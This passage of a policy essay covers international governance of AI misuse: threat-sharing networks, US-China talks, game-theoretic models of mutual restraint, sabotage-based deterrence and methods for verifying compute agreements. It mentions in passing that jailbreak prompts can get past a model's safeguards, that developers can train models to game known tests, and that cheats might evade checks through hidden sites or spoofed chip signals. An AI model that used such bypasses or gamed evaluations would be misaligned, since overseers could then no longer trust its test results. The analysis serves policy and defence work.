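The United Nations includes China and almost every country without an institute. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and don't cover military uses. The assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and scheduled its first session for July 2026 in Geneva. Governments can compare policies there, but the dialogue has no power to make binding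 rules or investigate an attack.

An annual report can help governments agree on the facts, but it comes out too slowly to warn anyone about an attack. The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings governments, companies and charities together, has proposed a threat-sharing network. Its plan, *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), cites an industry study in which the attackers in the fastest intrusions typically took data 72 minutes after getting in. Even a good warning system would rarely save the first victim of an attack this fast, but it could protect later ones.

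The Forum's network is meant to include AI developers, security firms, researchers, civil society groups and public agencies, and to combine evidence they now hold separately. Developers see an attacker's prompts but rarely learn whether the attack worked, while security firms see stolen data leaving a network or malware running on a computer, but not the prompts.

Combining these records could help answer the hardest question about premise 2, which is how much harm the models add. Combining them will be hard because they use different formats and there is no common standard for marking an attack as AI-related. The Forum planned to publish its first index of AI-related threats in November 2026 and to update it every year. It would then brief governments and bodies such as the UN and the G7.

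Members decide what to contribute and keep control of their own data. This makes it easier for rival companies to join, but it also lets a member leave out embarrassing cases. The Forum states that the network will not exchange warnings in real time. The network also cannot recover evidence that nobody has, which matters because the Forum reports that malicious users are moving to open-weight models.

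The World Internet Conference report, written by a mainly Chinese team, goes further. It recommends that countries connect their incident reporting so that one country's findings help to protect others, and it identifies cross-border exchanges of risk information and joint exercises as particular gaps. These recommendations come from scholars and companies and have no legal force. They are also in tension with Lee's observation that Chinese developers don't report crimes committed with their products. A Chinese rule requiring such reports would be a more convincing first step than another international forum.

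Middle powers have reason to build their own arrangements in case the United States and China stop talking. Chatham House suggests adding crisis response to the safety-institute network and setting up groups like those in which security companies already exchange warnings with governments. It also thinks these countries can bargain with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need stable systems and customers who trust them. The Medicare case shows that an easier first step is for each government to make sure foreign developers know whom to call and that somebody answers.

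### What a test result gives away

Sharing warnings is fairly safe, but sharing tests is riskier because a detailed result can teach the recipient how to attack. Suppose an American institute finds that a model can break into the software that runs hospital networks. It could tell its Chinese counterpart any of the following, from the safest to the most dangerous:

1. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on a simulated network.
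2. It got in through a flaw in a particular kind of login software.
3. These prompts got past its safeguards.
4. This is the full record of the attack, including the working code.

The first statement reveals little beyond how capable the model is. The second shows an attacker where to look, which can be enough for someone with a similar model to find the same flaw. With the third, the recipient could make the American model do the same thing through an ordinary account until the developer blocks the prompts. The fourth is a ready-to-use weapon, much like EternalBlue, and it works on any affected system until a fix is installed.

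A developer that learns a test's exact tasks can train its next model to do well or badly on them, which makes the score much less informative. A government that shares its best test with a rival may therefore have to write a new one.

Singer thinks the two countries should discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He thinks they should not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge about fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to consult AI companies beforehand so that officials don't give away secrets by accident, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

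These limits are sensible, but they reduce what each side learns. If the Chinese institute hears only that a model passed or failed, it can't tell whether the Americans tested it properly. Both sides can partly address this by testing the same open-weight model on harmless tasks and comparing scores. If the scores differ widely, they can look for the reason without exposing an unpatched flaw. Once software makers have fixed a flaw and users have had time to install the update, the institutes can share the details with much less risk.

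### Whether to talk to a rival

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American research group, argues that self-interest is enough reason for Washington and Beijing to hold talks, even if they don't trust each other. Crime is the best example, because a ransomware gang can use the same model to rob American and Chinese banks, and neither government gains if the gang succeeds.

Another argument for dialogue is that it reveals what the other side is doing. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says that dialogue gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" and helps them understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That gives Washington a good reason to attend but also gives Beijing a good reason to say little, and the same is true in reverse.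 Both governments will learn less about safety the more they treat the talks as a chance to spy.

Support for the talks and doubts about them cross party lines in the US Senate. When Semafor asked senators about the talks in May, Republican James Lankford wanted some kind of international agreement on limits, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was trustworthy and thought intellectual property theft was likely. The American accusations of large-scale distillation that followed in September make his concern more credible. But distillers use fake accounts, so refusing to meet Chinese officials would not stop them. The talks add to the risk only if officials disclose technical secrets, which Singer's limits are meant to prevent.

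Sceptics have a stronger case when they warn that talks can delay other work. Between the May summit and early December, the two governments agreed on a channel but did not define what counts as an incident. In the same period, the best downloadable models went from failing to complete AISI's simulated company network to roughly matching Mythos 5. Talks do harm if a government puts off patching its hospitals' software or testing new models because it expects a diplomatic solution. But governments do not have to wait, and the United States kept tightening its technology controls while it negotiated.

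Incident reports can also give false assurance. A government could appear cooperative by reporting a few minor incidents while concealing the serious ones, and its rival might then relax. A long silence doesn't prove bad faith, since OpenAI itself didn't know about the Medicare breach for weeks. Governments should therefore treat warnings as useful, but not take their absence as evidence that nothing has happened.

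Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors is a good subject for early cooperation because both governments share it. But any criminal can download the weights that Chinese companies publish, so a serious protocol would have to cover the release of weights as well as access to hosted models.

The aim also leaves out many of the worst attackers. In at least four of the seven main cases recorded between September 2025 and August 2026, the operators worked for a government or had suspected links to one. A state that orders an attack won't warn the victim, even with a good hotline in place. Sharing information can expose such attacks sooner but can't give the attacker's government a reason to stop.

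## Mutual restraint between rival states

Mutual restraint means that rival states each give up an option, such as a kind of attack or release, on condition that the other does too. A government gives up very little by opening an incident channel. It gives up far more by calling off its own hackers or stopping its companies from publishing their best models, and will do so only if it expects something from its rival in return. Without some mutual restraint, premise 5 covers little more than warnings and test results.

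### Restraint in use, release and development

A state can restrain its use of AI by promising not to attack certain targets, such as hospitals or power stations. It can restrain release by stopping its companies from publishing certain models or selling access to anyone who asks. It can also restrain development by making sure nobody in the country builds models with a particular ability.

| Restraint in | Example | Effect on criminals | Effect on states |
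|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No attacks on hospitals | Little, unless states also agree not to shelter gangs | Direct |
| Release | No open weights for the models best at hacking | Direct | Only on states that can't build such models |
| Development | No models trained to make pathogens deadlier | Direct | Direct |

A rule on use might have protected the organisations that GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group, broke into with Claude. It would not have stopped the French-speaking activist who attacked 42 organisations, because the activist was not party to any agreement. A rule on release would keep dangerous models away from gangs, but China's intelligence services don't need DeepSeek to release a model before they can use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a release rule under which developers could deploy a powerful model widely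 only after an evaluation had found its risks to international security manageable.

Limits on development would address misuse by both criminals and states, since nobody can misuse an ability that doesn't exist. But hacking skill grows out of general programming skill, as Moonshot's attempt to filter hacking skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, and defenders need the same skill to find flaws. Limiting it would probably require limiting capable models in general, and both countries would have to give up a great deal. They would give up much less by limiting a few narrow abilities in biology.

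### A game with two states

Game theory can show when such promises hold. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to restrain themselves, without knowing the other's decision. The following invented scores measure how good each outcome is for a state. Each state gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if neither does. If only one restrains itself, it gets 0 and its rival gets either 2 or 4, depending on how much the rival gains by taking advantage.

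| One state's choice | Its rival restrains itself | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| No restraint, small temptation | 2 | 1 |
| No restraint, large temptation | 4 | 1 |

Take the small temptation first. Let *p* be the probability, in one government's opinion, that its rival will restrain itself. On average, restraint is worth

3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

and no restraint is worth

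2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Restraint is better when 3*p* is more than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above 50%. If each government is 60% sure that the other will hold back, restraint is worth 1.8 and the alternative 1.6, so both hold back. If each is only 40% sure, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, and both refuse a deal that would have given each of them 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Talks, public promises and visible first steps can be enough to secure restraint because they raise *p*.

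With the large temptation, no restraint is worth

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.

Cheating always yields 1 more than restraint, even for a government that is certain its rival will keep its word. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust can't solve but a penalty can. If a government that cheats has a probability *d* of getting caught and then loses *F*, restraint is the better choice only when *d* × *F* is more than 1. With a penalty of 4, a 20% chance of detection is too low (0.8) and a 30% chance is enough (1.2).

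The penalty could be sanctions or the end of the deal. The cheat loses 2 for each year without the deal, because it gets 1 instead of 3. To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to be above 50% if the rival would walk away for one year, or above 10% if it would walk away for five. This threat works only when the cheat hasn't already gained something permanent.

How much a state is tempted to abandon mutual restraint depends on the kind of misuse. Publishing a model that could help someone make a deadly virus would bring a country little business and might kill its own citizens, so that case looks like a stag hunt. Wrecking a rival's hospitals in peacetime also looks like one, because it brings little gain and invites retaliation. Spying is a prisoner's dilemma, because a government benefits from reading its rival's secrets whether or not the rival does the same.

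Publishing models that are good at hacking probably falls in between. Uren quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, as saying in November 2025 that Chinese companies publish their weights partly to build acceptance abroad: "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". If American companies withheld their models, a Chinese company would have even more to gain from continuing to publish. But some of the attacks using these models would hit China.

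The temptation to cheat is largest in AI development. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If he is right, the gain from cheating could be far above 4 and might be permanent, in which case the threat to end the deal afterwards would not deter cheating.

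### The 2015 agreement on commercial spying

The best-known promise of restraint in cyberspace dates from September 2015, when President Barack Obama hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), each government promised that, to help its own firms compete, it would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. They also set up a hotline and twice-yearly ministerial talks on cybercrime, and agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations.

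The United States had made clear that there would be a penalty. In May 2014 its prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, nine days before the summit he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" and said he was prepared to take countermeasures.

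Hacking did fall. The security company FireEye examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The table combines FireEye's figures as reported by the Council on Foreign Relations and in The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. The two reports may not cover exactly the same operations.

| Time | Active operations |
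|---|---|
| 2013 | about 60 |
| Early 2015 | just over 30 |
| Shortly before the agreement | about 24 |
| May 2016 | fewer than 10 |

On these figures, the number fell by about 50, and about 36 of that drop came before the two presidents reached their agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and attributes it to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. But the number also more than halved after the agreement. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, concludes that the agreement was probably not a turning point but did a lot to speed up the decline. That seems fair, though the number was already falling and might have kept falling without the agreement.

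The counts also include only the break-ins that FireEye noticed, and the hackers may have become stealthier. David Sanger of the New York Times reported that his American intelligence sources thought much of the hacking had moved from China's army to its intelligence agencies (summarised in China Digital Times, 2016). Those agencies could argue that they were after national security secrets, which the agreement allowed.

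It is often hard to prove that a state has broken an agreement not to steal data for commercial gain, such as the one the United States and China made in September 2015. Between then and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 China-based groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected data about navigational software from an American technology company. Both a navy and a business could use that data, so nobody could tell whether the theft broke the agreement without knowing who received it.

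In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of its 2015 anti-hacking agreement with the US, although he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. China's foreign ministry replied that the accusation had no factual basis. That month the US Trade Representative reported that China "shows no sign of ceasing" its theft from American companies and that attacks had increased since the spring, according to MeriTalk. The Trade Representative had a motive to be harsh, because Washington was imposing tariffs on China. Those tariffs may also have weakened the agreement, since a penalty deters a country only if it can avoid the penalty by complying.

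The Obama-Xi cyber agreement is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because China apparently cut back on a profitable kind of hacking under threat of sanctions. But it is weak evidence for *mutual* restraint, because the United States gave up very little. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) cites the security scholar Herbert Lin's point that the wording exempted a wide range of espionage, which the United States wanted its own agencies to be able to continue.

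### The norm against damaging critical infrastructure

Two months before that summit, a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, had agreed on broader voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break international law, or knowingly support such operations. Obama and Xi welcomed the experts' report in their own agreement.

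The norm's record is poor. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya. WannaCry, the attack attributed to North Korea, hit British hospitals in 2017.

The latest case shows that a norm can do little when nobody knows who broke it. One night in early November 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores and spoiled the food. The attacks also affected French blood banks. In *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, Sabin (2026) quotes a former FBI official who considered Russia "a reasonable first suspect", while others suggested Iran. No clear evidence links the attacks to AI.

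The norm also leaves room for governments to prepare attacks. After the 2015 summit, American officials still reported finding malware in power grids, according to Sanger. As long as such malware does no damage, the government that planted it can say it has kept to the norm, even if it plans to switch off the power in a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They credit deterrence, because American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive attack with nuclear weapons. Ukraine, whose grid has been hit by cyberattacks, could make no such threat. The contrast suggests that the threat of punishment matters more than the norm against such attacks, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict, although some potential attackers of the American grid may have lacked the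 skill or had no reason to try.

AI makes the norm harder to uphold. If cheap models let more governments and gangs attack a power company, each attack will have more suspects, and the chance of identifying the right one will probably fall.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because that rival might be able to dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

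Each state would spy on the other's AI projects and make clear what it would not tolerate. If the rival went ahead, the state would first sabotage its training runs covertly and then, if that failed, attack its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. In terms of the game, the threat of sabotage is a very large *F*, and it doesn't require either side to trust the other.

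In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises the objections he and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, have raised. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war. Above all, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misunderstanding could set off the attack that the threat was supposed to prevent.

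Observation is the weakest part of the scheme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, for instance, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. Spies can also misread what they see. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, Washington might mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence.

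False alarms matter because they also bring a large penalty on states that have kept their word. Suppose sabotage lowers its victim's payoff by 20. If spies catch 30% of real breaches, a state that cheats can expect a payoff of 4 − 6 = −2. If they also wrongly accuse an honest state 20% of the time, the honest state can expect 3 − 4 = −1. Honesty is still the better choice, but both states would be better off with no deal and no sabotage, which gives each of them 1.

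Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, since states would spy on and sabotage each other's projects anyway, and that clear warnings and a known ladder of escalation would make this less dangerous. They also argue that a red line can be effective without being precise, as with attacks on the American grid, and that the threat of sabotage could push states towards agreements with proper inspections. They are probably right that governments will prepare sabotage whatever anyone recommends, but it is much less clear that announcing it as a doctrine would calm a rival.

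Whatever its merits against superintelligence, MAIM does little about cross-border misuse. A model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro is dangerous in a criminal's hands, but developing it is not a bid for world domination. Once its weights are online, destroying the data centre where it was trained does not stop people from using it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that stopping terrorists and other rogue actors requires a different approach, and their strategy includes separate nonproliferation measures to keep dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips from spreading.

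Mazarr proposes almost the reverse. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists designing biological weapons, and show restraint in using new abilities. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so his plan depends mostly on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. Resilience addresses misuse better than sabotage does because it also protects against criminals.

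Mazarr expects few malicious uses of AI to come from rival great powers, but Chinese and Russian groups with suspected government links account for several of the most serious hacking cases so far.

### Keeping the lead

Many American officials would rather protect their country's lead in AI than give up any of it in exchange for a promise. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the United States "the undisputed leader" while announcing plans for talks, Semafor reported. Companies protect the lead too. Anthropic, for example, refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

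The case for this view is strongest when cheating is easy to hide. A government that stops developing a capability while its rival continues in secret gets the payoff of 0 in the game, and it can't catch up quickly. The leading country's defenders also get the best tools first. Even Mazarr, who favours restraint, wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.

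But a lead of a few months does little to prevent misuse, and foreign operators misuse American models too. Trying to turn the lead into a monopoly could also provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. A country can keep its lead in development and still accept limits on release. Anthropic already holds back its most dangerous models without falling behind, so the United States would have to concede much less in an agreement on release than in one on development.

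It would ask more of China, whose leading companies publish their weights.

### Chinese positions

China's official statement on the AI dialogue in May did not mention anything that either side would give up. The government has also called AI a public good, which would make it awkward to stop companies from publishing models. Baker and colleagues found that China, like the United States, seemed to have backed away from stricter AI safety proposals for fear of falling behind. They quote a claim from the Chinese debate that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

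Chinese scholars have made more specific proposals, mainly about communication. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two governments to name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification and hold regular talks between officials and technical experts. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as dangers the two countries share. He treats chips, export controls and AI models themselves as areas of competition, which suggests that limits on releasing models would be harder to discuss.

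His colleague Zhou Bo goes a little further and says the two countries should develop common rules if they can. But he also praises China's emphasis on open-source technology and its value to poorer countries. China Daily is a state newspaper, so its editors presumably found these views acceptable, but the views are not government policy. Neither scholar suggests that China should restrain its own intelligence services.

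### Abilities that states want for themselves

American officials haven't offered to restrain their own government's hacking either. The hardest objection to mutual restraint is that governments value AI hacking for their own spying, so they may agree to restrain criminals but exempt themselves.

There is strong evidence that rival states want to keep their own hacking abilities. Four months before Xi promised to curb commercial theft, China's defence ministry said in its military strategy that the country would "expedite the development of a cyber force". The United States has a formal process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret for its own attacks. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that this process needs to change because AI is about to find many more flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues consider reciprocal restraint implausible because militaries badly want hazardous abilities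 such as AI hacking.

An intelligence service that can use AI to spy on a large scale will not give up that ability in return for a rival's promise that its own government can't easily check. In October 2026, the China-linked group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Sabin reports that the group combined an AI-powered hacking tool called Artex with DeepSeek and a commercial AI model, and that its targets included government agencies in Latin America, the Middle East and Europe.

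AI could, however, make it easier for governments to disclose software flaws instead of keeping them secret to exploit. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, observes that faster discovery may leave governments with fewer usable flaws. If defenders are likely to find a flaw within weeks, a spy agency loses less by reporting it to the software's makers now. But a model that keeps finding new flaws is more useful than any single exploit, so governments may become more willing to disclose flaws while holding on to their models.

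The objection is weaker for models that help make biological weapons. A deadly virus is useless for spying, so states have far less reason to exempt themselves from a ban on such models. Limits on release are also compatible with spying, and an intelligence service may even prefer that nobody else has its best model. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree out of self-interest to keep their most dangerous models off the internet, and that self-interest would make the agreement more likely to last.

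But governments don't always want to restrain criminals. The FBI blames North Korea for the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, and a state that profits from crime has no interest in stopping it. In China, FireEye found a mixture of government units, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals, with varying degrees of state support. A government could sign a promise while letting its contractors continue. The 2015 agreement tried to prevent this with the words "knowingly support", but that wording requires someone to prove what the government knew.

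An American-Chinese agreement on model releases would benefit most other countries, because fewer gangs would have the best models. It would help Taiwan and Ukraine much less, because the attackers they fear most work for governments that can build or obtain their own models.

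## Checking that a rival keeps its word

A government that restrains itself needs a way to check whether its rival is doing the same. Researchers have proposed many such verification methods for AI, but most are designed to detect large training runs and big data centres, and an attacker may need only a few machines.

### Time, secrets and false alarms

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a deal in which two countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The more chips a country has, the faster it can advance if it secretly starts again. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later.

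Deterring a cheat who can catch up so quickly takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to justify the deal after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to sign. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. But the example shows why checks that are good enough in the first year of a pause may not be good enough in the third.

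A promise not to publish a model leaves even less time for checking, because a check can prevent the harm only if it comes before the release.

Checks must also protect secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That information did not help either side build a better bomb. But an inspector who could copy a model's weights would have the model itself, so rival governments will not simply open their data centres to each other.

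Finally, a check can make a country look guilty when it has done nothing wrong, because a record that doesn't match may be a sign of cheating or of a software fault. The agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every mismatch as a violation, but if they excuse every mismatch, a country that cheats can blame the equipment. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on how they will investigate mismatches.

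### The main methods

Most proposals focus on AI chips, because developers need large numbers of them and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

The table compares the main methods. The estimates for chip tracking and inspection come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

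| Method | What it observes | Access it needs | Readiness | How a cheat could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | None | Ready | Use small or disguised sites |
| Energy monitoring | Electricity use | Help from power companies | Existing technology | Use sites no bigger than an ordinary business |
| Chip tracking | Who owns each chip and where it is | Sales records, factory visits or a signal from the chip | Registry in under a year, location signals in 2–4 years | Use old or smuggled chips, or fake a signal |
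| Data-centre inspection | Number and type of chips | Entry to the site | Under a year | Use a site that inspectors don't know about |
| Recording devices | What chips compute, or the data they exchange | Installation and constant guarding | Months to several years | Tamper with the device, or use other chips |
| Joint model testing | A model's abilities and safeguards | The model, or a secure computer running it | Pilot stage | Submit a different model, or hide its abilities |
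| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees know | Contact with employees | Ready | Rely on a small, loyal team |

Satellites are good at finding very large data centres. A data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If a government tried to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

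Electricity records have the same weakness. The container would draw about 0.1 megawatts, as millions of ordinary businesses do.

Tracking chips is more promising, at least for new ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre and count it again later. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million chips might still be unaccounted for, enough for a large secret project.

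Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

Joint testing has to establish that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried a version in which the chip keeps the model secret from the testers and the test secret from the developer. A bigger problem is the quality of the tests. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California warns that in 2026 models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

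Whistleblowers are useful because secret projects need staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet about a violation would be difficult. But a government could pick a small team and watch it closely, and the more work AI does, the fewer people a secret project needs.

### Three designs for rivals

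Two long reports from July 2025 and a working paper from June 2026 explain how rival states might combine these methods. All three agree that governments could verify a lot, but they disagree about what to trust and how long it would take.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) finds that states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. States can't yet verify rules about activity inside data centres, but they probably could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI weapons would still be hard to verify then.

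Harack and colleagues' plan depends on a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Each side could submit secret data for automatic checks there, and only the result would leave. They think devices attached outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because factories would have to make the chips and companies would have to replace their old ones.

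Baker and colleagues, mostly at RAND, propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement on its own, so the others are backups. Baker's team gives no date for when the system would be ready, and warns that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

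The 2026 paper is by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes that neither government trusts any chip the other has supplied. The system would work like this:

1. Devices on the cables in and out of a group of AI servers turn the passing data into digital fingerprints. These are short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal what it contains.
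2. The inspecting country receives only the fingerprints. The inspected country keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting country picks some fingerprints at random and demands the matching data, which goes into a sealed room at the inspected site.
4. Inside the room, each side's own computers repeat the calculation. They check that it gives the recorded result and that the agreement allows it.
5. If the computers agree, the verdict leaves on a cable that both sides can monitor.

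A cheat who ran a forbidden job on these servers would have to explain the traffic it produced, without knowing which parts the inspectors would check. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar method, in which inspectors measure how well a permitted calculation predicts what the servers sent out. A better prediction leaves less room to send out the results of secret work undetected.

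The sharpest disagreement is over whether rival states could rely on chips that both trust. One of the two approaches in the Oxford report uses "confidential computing", a security feature of some leading chips that lets two parties run a calculation without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Cankaya would largely give up on mutually trusted chips, noting that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's caution seems right for the United States and China, since each would expect the other to try to sabotage the equipment.

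The reports also disagree about how much to rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, whereas Harack and colleagues consider staff too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. Both agree that these checks would be the quickest to set up.

The gap between the time estimates is smaller than it looks. Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a design requirement for how quickly governments could install the system, not a prediction, and it comes from a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes. The five years in the Oxford report cover a much broader programme. Researchers at Cankaya's institute also have a reason to be hopeful, since the institute wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and a halt would need verification.

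None of the three designs solves the problem of hidden sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the recording step, does not cover undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

### Combining imperfect checks

No single method is reliable, but several together can be. Suppose each of five checks has a 30% chance of catching a violation. Each then has a 70% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, so the chance that at least one catches it is

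1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 1 − 0.168 = 0.832, or about 83%.

A higher chance of detection also means that a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating. However, the calculation works only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If all five start from the inspected country's own list of data centres, they would all miss a violation at a site that isn't on the list.

The next table shows the effect of such a shared blind spot. Each check still catches 30% of all violations, so it must catch more than 30% of those outside the blind spot.

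| Violations in the blind spot | Each check's success outside it | Violations caught by at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 83% |
| 25% | 40% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, the five checks together are no better than one. Even these figures are too optimistic if the cheat knows about the blind spot, because it would put every violation there and never get caught. Baker and colleagues likewise say that their own system's overall chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. Adding a whistleblower programme to satellite images is therefore worth more than adding a second satellite, because an employee may know about a building that looks like a warehouse from above.

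More checks also bring more false alarms. If each of the five checks wrongly flags an honest country 2% of the time each year, the country faces about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 64% chance over ten years. Waiting for two alarms before making an accusation would cut the yearly risk to an honest country to about 0.4%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a real violation from 83% to 47%. It would be better for inspectors to ask questions after the first alarm and demand an inspection after the second.

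### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Better verification technology can therefore come before the political will to use it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It inspects the sites they declare, installs tamper-evident cameras, and checks buildings for hidden rooms. But it depends on the consent of its members and can't enforce anything itself, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting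 its declared sites.

Like nuclear material, AI chips can be made in only a few factories. But chips give off no radiation, and from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. Algorithms also improve much faster than bomb designs do, so inspectors should worry about smaller and smaller quantities of chips over time.

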